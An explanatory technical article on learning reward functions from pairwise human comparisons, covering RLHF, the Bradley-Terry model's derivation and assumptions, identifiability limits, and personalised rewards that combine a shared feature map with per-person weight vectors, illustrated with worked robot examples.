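# Learning personal reward functions from pairwise comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model and the shared feature map

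## Learning what people want from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for getting an AI system to behave as people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a statistical procedure finds a scoring rule that agrees with most of them, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Roboticists developed much of the approach, and chatbot developers now use it routinely. The usual method fits one scoring rule to everyone's choices. A newer version, which three research groups published in 2025, gives each person their own scoring rule, built from parts that everyone shares.

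### Trajectories, policies and rewards

A trajectory, written τ, is a complete course of behaviour. For a robot, it is the sequence of situations the robot encounters and the actions it takes in them. For a language model, which is a program that generates text, it is the answer to a prompt. A policy is the rule that produces the behaviour, now usually a large neural network. A reward, written r(τ), is a number that measures how good a trajectory is. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm changes a policy by trial and error so that its trajectories receive higher rewards.

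A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want done have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would work. A rough approximation is risky, because training may well find behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wants.

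One alternative is to show the robot what to do and infer a reward from the demonstration. This fails where people cannot perform the behaviour themselves, for instance with a machine that has many joints and a body unlike a human one. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) notes that aggressive driving manoeuvres are also hard to demonstrate, and that people struggle to assign a numerical reward to a trajectory, such as deciding whether a slightly jerky lane change is a 6 or a 7.

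To make a comparison, a person only has to recognise the better of two trajectories. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, particularly for simulated robots. To rule out the effect of human inconsistency, they also tested both kinds of data using answers from a program with access to the true reward. On the robot tasks, fitting a reward to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the true reward totals, probably because those totals varied so much in scale. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better. So comparisons are generally easier for people to give, but whether they are also better training data depends on the task.

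One choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't by itself show whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Learning from comparisons therefore takes many choices and an assumption about how choices relate to rewards.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a model on people's comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe its three steps in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which applies them to summarising Reddit posts.

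To collect comparisons, the researchers first gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, earlier versions of it, and the post's author. Paid labellers saw two summaries at a time and chose the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset where agreement could be checked, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had worked out the criteria together, agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates don't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in taste.

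The second step is to fit a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it to give higher numbers to the summaries people chose than to the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model relates these numbers to choices by assuming that the chance a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

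In the third step, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Human judges preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

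The reward model makes the procedure practical. It scores trajectories in place of the human judge, so the policy can train on far more of them than anyone could look at. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

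Developers often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward and training a policy, because a reward fitted to early, clumsy behaviour may be a poor guide to later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score, so rallies went on indefinitely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the benefit of continuing to collect data depended on the task. For summarisation, labellers preferred the policy trained this way 71% of the time over one whose data came only from the original model. For continuing a text in a given style, the two ways of collecting data worked about equally well.

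### From handwriting samples to chatbots

The statistical idea is much older than the machines. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He based his method on the fact that an observer shown the same pair of specimens on different occasions gives different verdicts. He proposed that each specimen evokes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, so the proportion of times one specimen beats another gives the distance between them on a psychological scale. The distance is small when the proportion is near one half and grows as the verdicts become more consistent.

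Thurstone worked this out for a single observer who judges each pair many times. He thought it could be extended to a group whose members each judge every pair once, at least if the group is not "split in some curious way" because some members favour a certain detail of the handwriting and others dislike it. Personal reward functions are meant for groups that are split in this way.

The version used today, the Bradley-Terry model, has a slightly different curve and a different origin. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, giving each competitor a number he called its playing strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Chess ratings work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the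 other.

A chess federation can keep a number for each player, but a robot has no list of all the trajectories it might follow, so its reward has to be a function that can score a trajectory nobody has compared before. For simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues used a weighted sum of features that engineers wrote by hand, and a person's comparisons determined the weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same driving simulator and lists features of this kind: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight along the road and avoiding collisions.

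This is already a personal reward function, since each driver gets their own weights. Its weakness is the list of features. Katz and colleagues note that participants in the 2017 study had similar reward functions, and they suspected that the features were too coarse to distinguish driving styles. They had a neural network add one more feature, trained separately for each of 15 drivers. This improved predictions of the choices of 14 drivers, with gains of between 2% and 21%. But each driver had to answer 100 comparisons, and nothing learned from one driver carried over to the next.

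Christiano and colleagues had meanwhile dropped hand-written features. They trained a neural network to compute the reward from what the system observes, using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. A clip is only a piece of a trajectory, but the method adds up reward over its steps. This made the approach far more general, but the reward no longer represented an individual, because it was learned from the choices of everyone who labelled a task. When human feedback on the Atari games did somewhat worse than the same number of computer-generated answers, the researchers listed inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause, which treated disagreement as a kind of error.

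*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept that arrangement and applied the three steps to general requests instead of a single task such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The resulting models were called InstructGPT, and labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values more broadly. Labellers who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much as those who had, which is some evidence that the reward was not specific to the people who trained it. The researchers left for later work the question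 of how such models perform on requests where people disagree.

### When people disagree

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small example. A system has two possible answers to a subjective question; 51% of its users prefer the first and 49% the second. If the system cannot tell users apart, it can either always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of them dissatisfied every time, or give each answer in proportion to how many users prefer it, which leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

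The second policy does not reduce the total number of wrong answers, though it may seem fairer. A user picked at random gets the wrong answer 49% of the time under the first policy and 49.98% of the time under the second, and no other mixture of the two answers does better than 49%. Another million comparisons would establish more precisely that the split is 51 to 49, but the system would still give some users the wrong answer.

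Barreto and colleagues restate this as a game in which a player picks an answer and then a randomly drawn user judges it. They propose letting the player see who the user is before picking. On average this can never hurt, and it helps whenever the better answer differs from user to user. Suppose each person in the example picks their own favourite nine times out of ten. Always giving the first answer matches the user's choice 50.8% of the time, while giving each user the answer they prefer matches it 90% of the time. The advantage disappears if everyone has the same preference. The example also assumes a question of taste. If 49% of users preferred a false answer to a factual question, giving it to them would be no improvement.

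One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each person. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) consider this infeasible in most cases, since a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons and few users will provide that many. Another is to group people by age, country or personality and fit a reward model to each group, but Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that such categories can miss differences between people within a group.

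All three teams settled on the same compromise, splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part. The shared part is a feature map, a function that describes any trajectory by a few numbers and is the same for everyone. One number might track how long an answer is and another how formal it is, but nobody has to choose or name them in advance. The fitting procedure searches for the numbers that best account for many different people's choices. The personal part is a weight vector, with one weight for how much the person cares about each feature. A person's reward for a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features, much as in the driving simulator, except that a neural network replaces the engineers' formulas.

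Raters provide the comparisons used to learn the feature map. Their data needs only one addition to ordinary RLHF data, an anonymous label showing which rater made each choice. For a new person, the system keeps the feature map fixed and estimates only that person's weights. This step, called adaptation, needs far fewer answers than training a reward model from scratch; Shenfeld and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 questions.

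Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, call the result a reward-feature model and acknowledge that the other two groups proposed the same architecture concurrently. Barreto and colleagues analyse how the error depends on the number of raters and comparisons, while Shenfeld and colleagues focus on fitting the model reliably and choosing informative questions for a new person. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The other two teams allow negative weights, so a feature can count against an answer.

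Bose and colleagues also trace the idea to collaborative ranking, an older technique for inferring people's preferences over a large set of items. It starts with an almost empty table that has a row for each user and a column for each item, and fills the gaps by assuming that every row is a mixture of the same few patterns. With language models, the columns would have to cover every possible prompt and answer, which are far too many to list, so the three teams use a neural network to compute the entries of the shared patterns for any given text.

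## How a reward difference becomes a choice probability

Suppose Ana watches two recordings of a delivery robot crossing a room with people in it. Feature 1 measures the robot's speed, and feature 2 measures the distance it keeps from people. The robot goes faster in the first recording, where φ(τ1) = (3, 1), and keeps farther from people in the second, where φ(τ2) = (1, 2). Ana's weights are (1, 0.5), so she values one unit of speed as much as two units of distance. Her reward is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 for the first recording and 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for the second.

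The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two rewards into the chance that she picks the first:

P(τ1 preferred) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

For Ana this is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The model predicts that if she judged the pair a hundred times, with no memory of her earlier answers, she would pick the faster robot about 82 times. A difference of zero gives a probability of one half. As the difference grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

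### Value plus noise

The formula follows from a model of choice much like Thurstone's. Ana perceives each trajectory's fixed value, r1 or r2, plus a random error, and picks the one that seems better. The two errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail. The probability that an error is below x is exp(−e^−x).

To find the chance that τ1 wins, take each value x that Ana might perceive for τ1, multiply its probability density by the chance that τ2 seems worse than x, and add up the results:

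P = ∫ e^−(x − r1) · exp(−e^−(x − r1)) · exp(−e^−(x − r2)) dx

The last two factors combine into exp(−e^−x · (e^r1 + e^r2)). Substituting t = e^−x then leaves an integral with a simple answer:

P = e^r1 · ∫ exp(−t · (e^r1 + e^r2)) dt = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2), with t running from 0 to infinity

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r1 gives 1/(1 + e^−(r1 − r2)), which is σ(r1 − r2).

Thurstone used normally distributed errors instead. The chance is then Φ((r1 − r2)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If both models have the same spread of errors, their predictions are close except for very lopsided pairs:

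| Reward difference | Bradley-Terry | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 80% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 99.95% |

At a reward difference of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts that a person will choose the lower-reward option about once in 400 comparisons, while the normal model predicts about once in 2,100. One careless click on an easy pair therefore distorts the fit more under the normal model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives better empirical fit and mathematical convenience as the reasons for using the logistic curve.

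They also derive the formula for a crowd in which each annotator always gives the same answer to a given comparison, so the randomness comes from which annotator answers. When Ana is the only annotator, the noise can only be variation in her own judgement from one occasion to the next.

### Fitting a reward to choices

In practice the choices are known and the reward is not. Suppose Ana has made n comparisons. Write τi⁺ for the trajectory she chose in comparison i, τi⁻ for the one she rejected, and Δi for the reward of the first minus the reward of the second. The log-likelihood measures how probable a candidate reward makes all her choices together:

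ℓ = Σ log σ(Δi)

The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make ℓ as large as possible. It does so by repeatedly moving the weights a small distance along the gradient, the direction in which ℓ rises fastest:

∇ℓ = Σ (1 − σ(Δi)) · (φ(τi⁺) − φ(τi⁻))

Each comparison pushes the weights towards the features of the trajectory Ana chose and away from those of the one she rejected. The size of the push depends on 1 − σ(Δi), the probability that the current weights gave to the rejected trajectory. This factor is near 0 when the weights already strongly favoured her choice, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 1 when they strongly favoured the rejected trajectory. The push is therefore larger for pairs that the weights put in the wrong order than for pairs with similar rewards, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest for similar rewards. Mislabelled comparisons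 also have a large effect for this reason.

Suppose both weights start at zero and Ana picks τ1. The features differ by (2, −1) and the factor is 0.5, so the weights move in the direction (1, −0.5). This correctly raises the weight on speed but makes the weight on distance negative, even though Ana likes the robot to keep its distance. Her choice only showed that two more units of speed matter more to her than one unit of distance. Other comparisons have to correct the error.

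At Ana's true weights, the pushes average to zero, so the weights stop drifting. The push is 0.18 × (2, −1) when she picks τ1, which happens 82% of the time, and 0.82 × (−2, 1) when she picks τ2, the other 18% of the time.

If the features are fixed, this is logistic regression on feature differences, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The log-likelihood then has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. The features also allow learning from very sparse data. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different chatbots. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot, enough to estimate a separate score for each. In reward-model data, each answer typically appears in a single comparison. One win or loss is almost no evidence of an answer's score, but it helps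 estimate the weights, which apply to every answer.

### Behaviour with many steps

The reward for a robot's trajectory is usually the sum of the rewards for its steps. If the reward for taking action a in situation s is itself a weighted sum of features, the weights come outside the sum:

r(τ) = Σ w · φ(s, a) = w · Σ φ(s, a) = w · φ(τ)

Each feature of a trajectory is therefore the sum of that feature over its steps. For example, Ana's φ(τ1) = (3, 1) could come from three steps at speed 1, or from one step at speed 3 and two at speed 0.

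Ana's preference for τ1 is evidence about the trajectory's total reward, but not about which steps earned it. A neural network that scores individual steps would fit this comparison equally well whether it put all 3.5 points on the last step or spread them evenly. Further comparisons narrow the possibilities if the same steps appear in different combinations.

Summing can also hide something Ana cares about. A robot that stays one metre from a bystander for two steps has the same total distance as one that stays two metres away for the first step and touches the bystander on the second. No weight on total distance can separate the two, so the model would need another feature, such as a count of contacts.

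### Noise that differs from pair to pair

The derivation assumed that the errors in the two judgements are independent. Suppose Ana compares two clips with features (3, 1) and (3, 1.1), which are identical except that the robot keeps slightly further from people in the second. Her rewards differ by 0.05, so the model predicts that she picks the second clip 51% of the time. Side by side, she would probably pick it almost every time, because whatever makes her misjudge the speed in one clip also makes her misjudge it in the other, and the errors cancel. If she picked the second clip 95% of the time, fitting the model to such pairs alone would give a weight on distance of about 29 instead of 0.5.

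Economists call a related difficulty the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention as a standard criticism of this family of models. A commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, the model gives each of the three options a one-third chance, though the car should still have a one-half chance and each bus one-quarter.

The formula can still hold when the errors in judging the two clips are somewhat dependent. An error that affects both clips equally cancels out in the comparison, and the formula holds if the remaining error is logistic with the same spread for every pair. Pairs of near-duplicate clips break that condition because little error remains. Leaving them out of the data avoids the largest violations but also removes some very consistent answers.

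The opposite failure occurs when a large difference is hard to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the example of a fluent but subtly misleading answer. A person with limited time might choose between it and an honest answer almost at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would assign the two answers nearly equal rewards, although the person would strongly prefer the honest one after checking both.

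Xing generalises the model to allow for this. The log odds of a choice, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the reward difference under Bradley-Terry. In Xing's version,

log odds = η + β × (reward difference)

where β measures how much attention the person gives to that pair, and η is any tendency to pick one side regardless of reward. Both can vary from pair to pair. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the only effect is to rescale the reward, and Bradley-Terry remains correct.

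If β varies, the fitted reward can put options in the wrong order even when most choices on every pair are right. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to see. When each pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their total wins. With 100 choices per pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128, so the fitted reward puts B first.

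More choices of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Xing proves that, if η can take any value, every possible reward is compatible with every possible set of choice probabilities. Reducing the ambiguity requires outside information or restrictions on η and β. Response times and eye movements might provide such information, and a better procedure might make the important difference easier to see. Even when the model is otherwise correct, inattention increases the number of choices needed to establish which of two options is better. That number grows as 1/β², so half the attention requires about four times as many choices.

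*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) relaxes the noise assumption differently. Its model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, then calculates the chance that a rating drawn for one answer is higher than a rating drawn for the other. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every answer has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. Letting the distributions differ in shape allows some answers to be harder to judge than others, but the model still treats the two ratings as independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates.

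### Cycles and the order of presentation

Because every trajectory has a single reward, Bradley-Terry choices must be transitive. If Ana usually prefers A to B and B to C, she must usually prefer A to C, at least as often as she prefers A to B or B to C. More strictly, the log odds for A against C must equal the log odds for A against B plus those for B against C. Xing shows that a Bradley-Terry reward exists for a set of connected comparisons exactly when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

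A simple habit can break the rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose Ana chooses by speed when one robot is clearly faster, and by distance otherwise. Three clips have speed and distance features A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 3). A and B are close in speed, so she picks B for its greater distance. She picks C over B for the same reason. But A is much faster than C, so she picks A over C. No weights can reproduce these choices, because no single reward can rank B above A, C above B and A above C.

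Fang and colleagues illustrate the restriction with ten trajectories. These form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own choice probability, but Bradley-Terry has only nine free parameters to describe them all. The restriction is useful when it is roughly right, because it allows predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. Xing found cycles in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise. But those votes came from many people, and a group can have cyclic majorities even when each member is consistent, so they are weak evidence about any one person. If Ana's preferences really were cyclic, a better estimate of her reward would not help, because there would be no best trajectory to find.

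The model also assumes that Ana's answer doesn't depend on how the pair is presented. Suppose she favors whichever clip she sees first, which adds 0.5 to the log odds that she picks it. She then picks τ1 88% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. Showing the pair in random order brings the average to 81%, close to the 82% she would give without the bias. Another solution is to estimate the bias as an extra constant in the log odds, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

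Randomising the order doesn't remove a bias towards a feature of the trajectory itself. If Ana is drawn to familiar formats when she doesn't have time to read carefully, an answer in a familiar format gets a higher score in every comparison. This bias creates no cycles, and the fit treats it as part of her reward. The setting can also affect people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people changed their choices when they believed these would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm.

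### Summed reward or regret

Ana judged complete trajectories, but robot experiments often use short clips, and the summed reward of a clip leaves out what happens after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so someone who judged by summed reward would tend to prefer the first, in which the car is about to crash.

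Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how much reward the behaviour gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from situation s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end))

and the chance of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1). Take a task that costs one point per step until the agent reaches a goal, and two clips that both start six steps away. In one, the agent takes two steps towards the goal. It loses 2 points and ends where the best possible total is −4, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. In the other it takes two steps away, ends where the best possible total is −8, and has a regret of 4. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning. The summed-reward model gives it 50%, because both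 clips cost 2 points. For actions whose results depend on luck, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula so that it judges the decision and ignores the luck. Buying a lottery ticket can then count as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

To test the two accounts, the researchers hired people online to judge clips of a delivery van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep cost 50. Roads, roadblocks and coins changed the score by a point or two per step. The participants learned these values as sums of money and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

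Because the researchers had set the reward themselves, they could test whether regret or summed reward better predicted people's choices. On answers not used for fitting, the average loss (the negative log-likelihood per answer) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. Regret did better, but neither account predicted individual answers very well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still varied with how much each clip had improved or worsened the van's position, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

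The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The setup somewhat favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model's policy did worse than one that moved at random.

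*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), examines why the standard method works so well if people judge by regret. In that case, the method learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action in each situation scores zero and the others score below zero. If the estimate is exact, using it as a reward produces the same optimal behaviour as the true reward. Estimation errors can cause trouble when an agent can revisit a situation, because a loop whose estimated scores add up to more than zero would reward the agent for repeating it forever.

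The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less plausible when they barely understand the task. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for what is likely to follow a clip without making all of the regret model's assumptions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. Showing participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, or training them to follow the chosen model, brought their choices close to its predictions. Showing these values is impractical outside an experiment because it requires already knowing the reward. When trained participants moved to a new task, their choices no longer followed one model, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller and less consistent effects.

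The two accounts agree on complete trajectories that begin in the same situation, if actions have predictable results. Because the trajectories share a start and no reward remains to be earned at the end, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. This applies to Ana's example. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the accounts also effectively coincide for single decisions, which is how most language model training treats an answer.

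### What one person's choices leave undetermined

Even if the choice rule were correct and Ana answered unlimited questions, parts of her reward could remain unknown. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. A constant added to every reward is not identified. For example, adding 10 to both of Ana's rewards gives 13.5 and 12, but the chance that she picks τ1 is still 0.82.

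For language models there is a separate constant for every prompt, because people normally compare answers to the same prompt. So a reward of 3.5 for an answer to one prompt and 2 for an answer to another does not show that the first answer is better, and no particular reward marks an answer as good enough. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model does not require the prompts to match. In their experiments, comparing answers across prompts produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were alike. But the annotators were reward models, which can easily put unrelated answers on one scale, while a person may find it harder to say whether a recipe is better than a poem.

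Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the goal of a robot's task. The constant cancels when two clips have the same number of steps, so it can't be detected from choices between them. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where the summed-reward model performed catastrophically until they added a workaround.

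Choices alone can't separate the scale of the reward from the amount of noise. If Ana's weights were (2, 1) and her errors were twice as large, she would make the same choices equally often. Researchers usually fix the noise at a standard size, so the overall size of her weights measures how consistently she chooses, which may differ from how strongly she feels. The ratio between the weights doesn't depend on this convention, so Ana values one unit of speed as much as two units of distance either way.

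Her answers would reveal less if they contained no noise. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either loses 10 or wins some positive amount, with equal chances. Someone who judges outcomes without error always prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing. Those choices are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. With Bradley-Terry noise, the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. The sizes of the rewards are therefore less certain than their order. Consistent answers also make the weights harder to fit, because if some set of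 weights predicts every choice correctly, doubling them always improves the fit. The procedure therefore needs a penalty on large weights to stop them from growing without limit.

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function leave Bradley-Terry choice probabilities the same. One such change, potential shaping, assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), which is zero for situations that end the task, and adds Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the reward for each step. Over a complete trajectory the intermediate numbers cancel, so the total changes only by −Φ(start). (If later rewards are discounted, multiplying Φ(next situation) by the same per-step discount factor gives the same result.) When Φ is equal for all possible starting situations, every total shifts by the same amount, so comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect the change.

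This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because potential shaping doesn't change which policies are best. These comparisons also leave open the reward for steps that no trajectory can reach, which matters if the robot later moves somewhere it can reach them. Comparing fragments of any length, including a single step against no steps at all, would remove every ambiguity except the one about impossible steps, and would even determine the constant per step. But these would be very strange questions to ask a person.

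### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models often don't need the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward only needs to know how the answers rank. Any function that rises whenever the true reward rises would lead it to the same answer.

They propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won or lost its comparison, and uses the classifier's log odds as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and simulated annotators, they used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In the tests that varied the error rate, the simulated choices followed a logistic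 curve like the one Bradley-Terry assumes, so a wrong assumption about the curve can't explain why the classifiers did better when more labels were wrong.

A system that adds rewards together needs their relative sizes as well as their order. Suppose one trajectory has step rewards of 3 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. The second has the higher total, 4 against 3. Squaring each step's reward keeps the steps in the same order but gives the first trajectory the higher total, 9 against 8. A personal reward is also a sum, in this case of weighted features. Squaring Ana's rewards of 3.5 and 2 would leave τ1 ahead, but the results would no longer be weighted sums of speed and distance, and one unit of speed would no longer add the same amount to every trajectory's reward.

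## One feature map for everyone, one weight vector per person

Ben watches the same two recordings as Ana. He agrees that the robot is faster in the first and keeps farther from people in the second, but he cares much less about speed. His weights are (0.2, 1.5), so his reward is 0.2 × 3 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.1 for the first recording and 0.2 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.2 for the second. The chance that he picks the first is σ(−1.1), or about 0.25, compared with 0.82 for Ana.

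The same formula covers both of them. For any person h,

r_h(τ) = w_h · φ(τ)

and putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(h prefers τ1 to τ2) = σ(w_h · (φ(τ1) − φ(τ2)))

Only w_h, a list of d numbers, differs from person to person. Here the features of the two recordings differ by (2, −1), so a person is more likely to choose the faster robot if twice their weight on speed is more than their weight on distance. Ana is therefore more likely to choose the faster robot (2 against 0.5), and Ben is more likely to choose the slower one (0.4 against 1.5).

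The formula assumes that people see the same features in a trajectory and differ only in how much they value each one. If Ana judged a trajectory by its distance from the nearest adult and Ben by its distance from the nearest child, one distance feature would not be enough for both.

It also assumes that everyone's reward is a combination of the same d functions. Suppose Carla's weights are (0.6, 1), halfway between Ana's and Ben's. Her rewards for the two recordings are 2.8 and 2.6, also halfway between theirs, and the same is true for every other recording. This restriction makes it possible to learn about Carla from other people's choices.

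### What a pooled fit recovers

Suppose a company collects equally many choices from Ana and Ben and throws away the names. The first recording wins 53% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.13. Ana's true difference is 1.5 and Ben's is −1.1, so the pooled reward describes someone nearly indifferent between the two robots.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In this example, the hidden context is the rater's identity. It could also be the day of the week or which of two sets of instructions a labeller was following.

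When some context is hidden, a pooled fit provably ranks trajectories by their Borda count, if the reward model is flexible enough to give each trajectory any reward and every pair appears equally often in unlimited data. A trajectory's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

In a third recording, τ3, the robot moves twice as fast as in the first and keeps the same distance from people, so φ(τ3) = (6, 1). Ana's reward for it is 6.5 and Ben's is 2.7.

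| Choice | Ana | Ben | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ1 over τ2 | 82% | 25% | 53% |
| τ1 over τ3 | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| τ2 over τ3 | 1% | 62% | 32% |

On average, τ1 beats the other two recordings 37% of the time, τ2 does so 39% of the time and τ3 74% of the time. The pooled fit therefore ranks τ2 above τ1, even though τ1 beats τ2 in direct comparisons and has the higher average reward. Ana likes τ3 so much that she rarely picks either of the others over it, so her comparisons with τ3 reveal little about her preference between τ1 and τ2. Ben's comparisons with τ3 show his preference clearly, which is enough to reverse the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair.

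The pooled weights in this example are about (0.36, 0.80). Each is smaller than the average of Ana's and Ben's corresponding weights, because the fit treats their disagreement as noise.

Except for some unusual distributions, a pooled fit ranks options by average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. This is a reasonable description of random error but a poor one of differences in taste, because people who like one fast robot more than average tend to like other fast robots more too.

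The consequences are worse when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the rest. The average gain is 3.2 points, but most comparisons favour the answer that omits the grant, so a reward model trained on them scores that answer higher. More data of this kind would not help. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

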